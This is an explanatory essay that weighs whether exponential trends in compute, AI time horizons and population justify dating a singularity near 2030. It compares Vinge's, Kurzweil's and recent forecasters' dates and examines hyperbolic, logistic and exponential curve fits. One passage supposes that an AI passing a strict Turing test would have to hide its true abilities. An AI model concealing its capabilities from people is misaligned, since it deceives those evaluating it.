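# Can a date around 2030 be justified as the point where exponential trends make the future unpredictable?

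## What the claim says and who places the transition around 2030

The technological singularity is a supposed transition after which people could no longer foresee the course of human affairs. In most versions of the idea the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human ability. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of something like it in the 1950s. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its best-known form, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, took it to a wide public. Some forecasters also put a date on the transition, often within a few years of 2030. The reasoning behind such a date has roughly this form:

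1. Several quantities, such as computing power, training data, electricity and economic output, grow exponentially.
2. They will keep growing at that pace until about 2030.
3. Together they will then carry the world across some threshold, for instance AI that matches human intelligence.
4. Nobody can predict what lies beyond that threshold.

Kurzweil states much of this chain in one sentence of *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he writes that "convergent, exponential technological trends are leading to a transition" that will transform humanity. The trends he means are cheaper computing, a better understanding of human biology and engineering at ever smaller scales. But he dates the transition to 2045.

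The steps in the argument are separate claims. Computing power could grow on schedule until 2030 without any AI system matching human intelligence. Even if one did, the following decade could be no harder to forecast than the last one.

### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The formula is x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ, where x₀ is the starting amount, g is the yearly factor and t is the number of years. With g = 4, an amount of 1 becomes 4 after one year, then 16, 64, 256 and, after five years, 1,024. The amount soon becomes enormous but never infinite, and no year marks a change in how it grows, because it quadruples every year.

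Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Where the knee appears on a graph depends on the scale of the axes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from any position on the curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you."

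Kurzweil also describes double exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. He estimates that the pace of technological change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would include about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He notes that growth rates stay finite even on this curve.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time, at least mathematically. Its percentage rate rises with the quantity itself, so a larger amount doubles sooner than a smaller one. The simplest formula is x(t) = C / (T − t), where C is a constant and T a fixed date. If C = 10 and T = 10 years, the quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. It reaches 2 after five years, when its growth rate is 20%, then 4 after seven and a half years and 8 after eight and three-quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely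 many fit into ten years. The formula divides by zero at t = 10, which is called a finite-time singularity. No population or economy can become infinite, so the formula must stop describing the real quantity before then.

A logistic curve begins like an exponential one and then levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · g⁻ᵗ), where K is the ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, roughly doubles each year at first and can never exceed 1,000. After five years it is 31, while pure doubling would give 32, a difference few observers could detect. After ten years it is 506 rather than 1,024, and after fifteen it is 970 rather than 32,768.

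Kurzweil uses a story about lily pads to show how late exponential growth becomes visible. The pads on a lake double in number every few days. Their owner sees them covering less than 1% of the water and leaves on holiday. After seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. The story also contains a limit to growth, because the lake has no room for the pads to double again.

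### Three meanings of "singularity"

The finite-time singularity is a property of a formula, and it can occur in population or output curves that have nothing to do with AI. Writers on technology more often mean one or both of two other things by "singularity".

One is a runaway growth of machine intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His argument depends on whether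 each machine can design a better successor, and it involves no infinite quantity or growth curve.

AI companies now call this process recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses "singularity" similarly, to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Axios reported that the industry had not achieved the full process as of August 2026, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

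The other meaning is a limit to foresight. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He also cited the physicist Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a talk with von Neumann, who described accelerating technology as approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". In his version, the runaway causes the failure of foresight, because minds greater than ours would be driving events.

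Kurzweil borrows the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it can mean the undefined result of dividing by zero, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. He insists that it is a metaphor. He writes that exponential growth does not imply infinity, and that the comparison only expresses how hard the change is to comprehend with present human intelligence. His limit to foresight also depends on the observer, because history would seem to rupture for people with unaided brains, while people who had merged with AI would think fast enough to adapt.

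### Compute, FLOP and AGI

Most of the dates near 2030 rest on the growth of AI, and forecasters state them using a few technical terms. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds data through the network, compares the output with a reference and adjusts the parameters to make the next output more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

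Benjamin Todd writes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, that training compute for AI models has grown more than fourfold a year. If trends hold, companies will be able to train a model with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by around 2028, a thousand times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second would need about 80 billion years to do that many.

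Better algorithms add to the gain because they get the same performance out of fewer calculations. Forecasters multiply the two effects and call the product effective compute. By Todd's figures, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms contribute a factor of three, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Writers differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts. According to Live Science, these include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

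Kurzweil uses a Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He has a bet with Mitch Kapor on the outcome, and they agreed on rules harder than those of most versions of the test. Kurzweil expects any machine that passes to already be far better than the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this to pass, because instantly answering every mathematical problem would reveal that it is a machine.

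### Who names which date

A friend pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, so he gave specific dates to avoid the same evasion. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and in 2003 he still thought it reasonable.

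Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. In an interview with Science Friday, an American radio programme, he said a machine might pass the test sooner but kept the 2045 date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, reports that he judged the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

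The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. The least demanding is the automated coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human programmers rather than the AI that writes its code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone, the date it is equally likely to arrive before or after, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

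In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two higher milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. At the turn of the year, the group's model also predicted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2034, while Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

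Two AI executives say that the singularity has already begun. In January the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, had said so on a podcast and had compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity."

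Altman describes a gradual transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), whereas Kurzweil describes an unmistakable break. Only a month earlier, Altman had said he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Together, the two statements place Altman's singularity before the arrival of superhuman AI, whereas Vinge used the word to mean that arrival.

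| Who | When stated | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence |
| Kurzweil | 1999, 2005, 2024 | By 2029 | AI reaches human level and passes a strict Turing test |
| Kurzweil | 2005, 2024 | Around 2045 | The singularity: people merge with AI and extend their minds millions-fold |
| Benjamin Todd, 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | 2028 to 2032 | AI progress slows, or AI overcomes the bottlenecks itself |
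| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2028 (median) | Automated coder |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Before 2028 (35–65% chance) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Elon Musk and Sam Altman | 2026 | Already begun | "The singularity", in each man's own sense |

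Several of these dates fall within five years of one another, but they refer to different things: a conversation test, a company's choice between programmers and software, and the possible end of a boom. If a machine passed Kurzweil's test in 2029, we still wouldn't know whether any company could do without its human researchers. Todd's window would be right even if no transition came, because he argues that the inputs to AI cannot keep growing at their present pace much beyond 2030, so progress must either slow or be driven by AI itself.

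Of the people in the table, Vinge comes nearest to the whole four-step claim. He used a steady trend to predict superhuman intelligence by 2030 at the latest, and held that the old models would fail from then on. But he relied on computer hardware alone, and 2030 was the end of a 25-year range. Kurzweil uses several trends and predicts a change too great to comprehend, but he dates it to 2045. Todd also uses several trends, and his dates fit the claim, but he expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 which way AI will go.

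## How a growth curve is turned into a date, and how uncertain that date is

Many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). An exponential curve has no special date, so to get one they have to add a threshold, a level of the growing quantity at which they expect something important to happen. A hyperbolic curve needs no threshold, because fitting it to data gives the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

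### Adding a threshold to an exponential

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the wait until it reaches a threshold is

waiting time = ln(threshold / present value) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose some change in AI requires a thousand times as much training compute as companies use today. If compute grows fourfold a year, the wait is ln 1,000 / ln 4 = 6.91 / 1.39, or 5.0 years. Counting from December 2026, that gives the end of 2031. With growth of 1.5-fold a year, the same threshold lies 17 years away, at the end of 2043.

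| Yearly growth factor | Wait for a thousandfold rise | Extra wait if the true threshold is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.5 | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 17.0 years | 5.7 years |

The last column matters because thresholds are usually guesses, and a wrong guess shifts the date more when growth is slower. A forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too low gets a date less than two years too early at fourfold annual growth, but almost six years too early at 1.5-fold growth.

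AI Impacts traces Kurzweil's date of 2045 largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would severely disrupt human society. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ computations a second by the early 2030s. If he had set his threshold at a million times all human intelligence instead of a billion times, and the yearly output of computing power had doubled every year, his date would have been ten years earlier.

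The growth factor can be as uncertain as the threshold. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a thousandfold rise, or ten doublings, would take 5.8 years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update in early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold rise would take three years.

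The formula also treats every tenfold rise as an equal step, but whether the steps are equal depends on the units. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has settled which scale is right. Time horizons have a natural unit, but tenfold rises can still differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore advance from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a forecaster cannot assume the next tenfold rise will be as easy as the last.

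### Reading a date off a hyperbola

In February 2026 the blogger Cam Pedersen published a countdown to Tuesday, 18 July 2034. His post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is partly a joke, and he calls the exercise "unhinged", but he explains the method carefully. He fitted the curve

x(t) = k / (T − t) + c

to five measures of AI progress, where T is the date of the singularity and k and c adjust the height of the curve. The measures were scores on a knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by AI and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

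Pedersen first looked for the single date that best fitted all five measures, but the fit kept improving as he moved the date later. A hyperbola whose singularity is far in the future is nearly straight over a few years, and a straight line fits noisy data well. He then tested each measure separately, looking for a date at which the hyperbola fitted better than at earlier or later dates, and found one only for the count of papers. When he left that count out, the best-fitting date moved to the edge of his search range. When he corrected three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found, the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

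The 2034 date therefore depends on how often researchers write about emergence. Pedersen drew the same conclusion: "the metric that's actually going hyperbolic is human attention, not machine capability." He also calculated a 95% confidence interval for the date by shifting the date until the fit became clearly worse. The interval accounts for noise in the paper counts, but not for the possibility that the curve isn't a hyperbola. The 1960 population formula that gave a date of November 2026 also assumed a hyperbola.

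A fit to AI ability itself shows how much the date can depend on the exact formula. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a forum post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, used the formula H = A / (T − t)^q, where H is the time horizon, A is a constant and T is the date when H becomes infinite. The author had to choose the exponent q. The fit put T at 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2, 15 November 2026 with q = 3 and December 2027 with q = 5. The author thought exponents above 3 implausible, by analogy with physical systems. The first three dates have now passed, and time horizons are still finite.

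The post originally reported that the hyperbola fitted better than an exponential. A reader noticed that the author had fitted the two curves in different ways. The author fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in hours, so the latest and longest time horizons counted most, but fitted the exponential by minimising proportional errors, which gives early models as much weight as late ones. The author then compared the two curves by their errors in hours. When the reader fitted both in hours, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author accepted the correction.

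*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical reanalysis, also tried a formula with a finite-time singularity. The data barely moved the estimated date of the singularity from where the author's initial assumptions had placed it.

AI progress can speed up without following a hyperbola. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves, including a hyperbolic one, predicted results they had not yet been fitted to. Three of four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines described those three measures best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. For time horizons, Epoch AI used a logarithmic scale, on which a straight line means exponential growth. Several steadily accelerating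 curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data could not determine the exact rate.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A forecaster who sees only the early part of a logistic curve cannot easily tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. In the earlier example, a quantity starts at 1, roughly doubles each year at first and can never exceed 1,000. Raising the ceiling to 10,000 changes the quantity's value after five years only from 31.0 to 31.9, but makes it about eight times as large after fifteen years.

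A logistic curve falls short of an exponential by almost the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 3% of its ceiling it is 3% below the exponential, and at half its ceiling it is half as high. Noisy measurements can hide even a large gap. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If an exponential trend had predicted 12 hours for that date, a logistic curve halfway to its ceiling would have predicted 6, which is also within the interval. Forecasters can narrow the range by combining many models, but only if they know the general shape of the curve.

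*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that the slowdown might already have begun. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released from 2019 to November 2025. Its midpoint, after which yearly gains shrink, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, METR had minimised proportional errors, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors on the original scale. The same mismatch led to the mistake in the hyperbola post. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair, and presented a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth.

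They also suggested why a plateau could follow a long exponential trend. In their model, AI ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own logistic curve. They proved that if the midpoints are evenly spaced, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then levels off. Each new technology takes over as the previous one slows. Under this model, the trend lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving, and one cannot tell from the past curve whether another is coming. Ge and colleagues fitted a version with two components, basic language ability and reasoning. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for language ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened.

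Later results count against both fits. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. Lee gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours in August 2025, two months after the supposed midpoint, which would put the ceiling at roughly six hours. Six months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that ceiling. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. How far these results carry over to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks AI could complete still grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

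The reanalysis of METR's data that tried a finite-time singularity also compared four other curves, including one that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well, but their dates for reaching a time horizon of one month differed widely, as did their dates for 125 years, a length the author links to the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

| Curve | One month reached | 125 years reached |
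|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average estimates. For the 125-year threshold, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with the exponential curve and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. The choice of curve alone determines whether the central date comes before 2030, well after it or not at all, and the author concluded that the data give little basis for choosing one.

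### A forecast that AI's present wave will fade

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled the yearly running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 as the sum of three logistic waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third wave is by far the largest, with a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, compared with 15 and 63 for the earlier two. As a check, they fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023 and again found a midpoint in 2024. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore considered a singularity in the foreseeable future unlikely.

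The three-wave curve explains 99.96% of the variation in the totals, while a plain exponential explains 94.5%. But another formula in the comparison, taken from the study of financial bubbles, explains 99.95%. It describes growth that builds towards a critical date, so two formulas with opposite implications fit the same record almost equally well. The data also end before the third wave's fitted midpoint. By 2023 that wave had reached only about 42% of its estimated ceiling and the yearly additions had not yet begun to fall, so Jin and colleagues had to infer both the peak and the decline in additions from the shape they had assumed.

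Jin and colleagues' data count systems and papers, and these counts can level off while the systems themselves improve faster. Epoch AI's results suggest that this happened. Three of its four ability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, around when Jin and colleagues put the peak. Reasoning models could count as the breakthrough that their forecast allowed for, although they regarded the language models of their time as extensions of existing methods. The predicted decline after 2035 remains untested, but the claim that progress was fastest around 2024 does not hold for AI ability.

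### How quickly forecast errors grow

Even with the right type of curve, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Researchers have measured this on older technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available in some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including computer memory and beer. They used earlier data to predict later costs that were already known. Simple exponential decline did nearly as well as the best formula. One more complicated formula fitted past data well but predicted badly, so a good fit alone is not enough reason to choose a curve. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity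 from home solar power to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, which means the top of the range was more than 25 times the bottom, compared with 4 times for 2020.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth in error. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error is then proportional to

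τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which the forecaster repeats in every future year. With ten years of past data, the sum is 1.1 for a one-year forecast, 7.5 for five years and 20 for ten, so the typical error after ten years is about four times the error after one. The formula described the growth of errors well in more than 6,000 hindcasts covering 53 technologies. At horizons beyond eleven years, there was some evidence that progress had been slower than the forecasts.

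Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. On a logarithmic scale, the typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Solar panels, whose price fell by about 10% a year, still had a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. For DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, the typical shock was almost as large as the average yearly improvement.

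This relationship gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in an AI date. Fourfold yearly growth is a rate of 1.39 on the logarithmic scale, so the typical shock would be about 1.07. With ten years of past data, the typical error of a five-year forecast would be 1.07 × √7.5, or 2.9, which equals 2.1 years of growth in compute. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to cluster, which raises the error to about 2.8 years. A threshold dated to the end of 2031 would then have about a one-in-three chance of falling outside the period from early 2029 to late 2034. This calculation applies their relationship to faster growth than their data covers, since even DNA sequencing improved only about 2.3-fold a year, and training compute may grow more steadily than their technologies did. But if the relationship holds, faster growth hardly reduces the error in the date, because the shocks grow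 along with the rate.

Past forecasting success also depended on rising production. Under an older rule, Wright's law, costs fall as the total number of units ever made rises, whatever the year. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Wright's law and a simple trend over time give nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. The data contain few technologies whose production fell sharply, so they give little guidance on what happens to a trend when investment largely stops.

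## Long-run population and output curves that point to 2026 to 2050

Estimates of world population and economic output go back thousands of years, while measurements of AI ability cover only a few. For most of that longer period, both population and output grew faster than exponentially. Since 1960, researchers have fitted hyperbolas to these estimates without using any data on AI, and many of the fitted curves go to infinity at a date between 2026 and the 2050s.

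### The 1960 "doomsday" formula

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because more animals compete for the same food, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could therefore do better against nature than a smaller one, and its growth rate could rise with its size.

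The simplest law of this kind is

dN/dt = N²/C

where N is the number of people, t is the date and C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of N/C. The law also means that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. It must therefore reach zero at some date t_s, so the solution is a hyperbola:

N = C / (t_s − t)

Von Foerster and colleagues let the exponent on the time remaining vary, and the best fit was 0.990, almost exactly the simple law's value of 1. They estimated C at about 180 billion person-years and t_s at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%.

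The exact day was a joke. The fraction 0.87 does correspond to the middle of November, but a margin of 5.5 years makes the month meaningless. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and in 2026 it falls on a Friday. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to argue for birth control. Von Foerster's paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

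The paper's claims about the fit were more serious. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, using the same formula and the population estimates of his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the formula could not hold that far back, when there were too few people to communicate.

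The table compares the formula with real population figures. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the figures up to 1990, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the six billion mark in October 1999. The 2023 figure, which Yakovenko used, comes from the World Bank.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
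|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.7 | about 6.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For the start of 2025 the formula gives 96 billion.

The real population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that it was still above the prediction in 1994, about halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell below around 1993.

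The change appeared much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. Under the formula, the growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left until the formula's end date, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1979 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. In 1990, the total population was still above the formula's prediction, although the growth rate had started to fall 22 years earlier. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had recommended.

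### Why population growth sped up and then slowed

Von Foerster and colleagues gave little explanation of how a larger population would grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one based on inventions and food. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions. Everyone can use an invention at the same time, because one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it. Better technology produces more food, so the population grows until living standards fall back to their old level, and the larger population then invents even faster.

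In Kremer's simplest model, output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is a number below 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A · p^(α−1). If this always returns to the same level, population must grow at 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology. Technology grows at a rate g · p, where g is each person's research productivity. Combining the two gives

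population growth rate = g · p / (1 − α)

This is the 1960 law again, with C equal to (1 − α)/g.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. For each additional billion people, the yearly growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population size explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. That slope corresponds to a C of about 190 billion person-years, close to the 1960 value, although Kremer's data went back much further.

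Population and technology might have risen together for some other reason, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have advanced the most by 1500, when regular contact resumed. The four regions' technology ranked in order of land area. Population density also fell from about 4.9 people per square kilometre in the Old World to 0.36 in the Americas and 0.03 in mainland Australia. If technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of this technology ranking would be 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and the model predicts the ranking better than the densities. When Kremer matched the model to the Old World, it predicted only about 0.06 people per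 square kilometre for the Americas, rather than 0.36.

Population limits the loop because it can grow only so fast, while the growth of technology keeps accelerating as the number of inventors rises. Eventually technology outgrows population, and income per person rises. In poor societies, higher income has historically led to faster population growth. In rich societies it slows population growth, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and partly because people receive more education. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, without famine or environmental collapse.

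By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. His preferred statistical test found little evidence of a break in 1970, because earlier growth rates had varied so much. He still inferred a break, because growth had fallen below the trend as a result of rising incomes rather than war or disease. The decline has since become unmistakable. Extra output no longer leads to extra people, and whether AI could restore that loop by doing the inventing itself is a question about economic growth.

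### A singularity read as a population peak

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population curve using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. Before about 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Growth then became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the data follow a hyperbola with a C of 263 billion person-years and a t_s of 2030. This is close to the date calculated in 1960, but Yakovenko's fit covers only the three centuries after growth changed, so it gives little support to the idea that one law describes two thousand years of population history.

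After 2000 the population fell below this hyperbola. To describe the slowdown, Yakovenko changed the formula to

N = C / √((t_s − t)² + τ²)

with τ equal to 32 years. Far from 2030 the extra term hardly matters. Near 2030 it stops the denominator from reaching zero, so the population reaches a maximum of C/τ, or about 8.2 billion. Yakovenko's full fit gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

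The formula is symmetrical around t_s, so its peak has to fall at the date of the old singularity and its decline has to mirror the rise. Other ways of removing the infinity give different futures. In an earlier formula by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, the yearly increase peaks at t_s and the population then levels off. Yakovenko rejects it because the yearly increase peaked decades before 2030. His objection is sound, but it does not show that the population itself must peak at t_s.

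The World Bank's figure of 8.06 billion for 2023 is close to Yakovenko's curve. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* gives a population of around 8.3 billion in 2026, which would already exceed the curve's peak. The World Bank series runs slightly below the United Nations one, so a small excess isn't conclusive. The curve disagrees more with United Nations projections for the coming decades, in which the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and is about 10.2 billion at the end of the century, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

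An early peak is still possible. Resilience's *Peak Population Projections* (2024) describes two admittedly crude fits to recent trends and concludes that nobody should rule out a peak by 2042, or even 2033. Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, but a margin that wide removes most of the significance of 2030.

### How weakly the population record fixes a date

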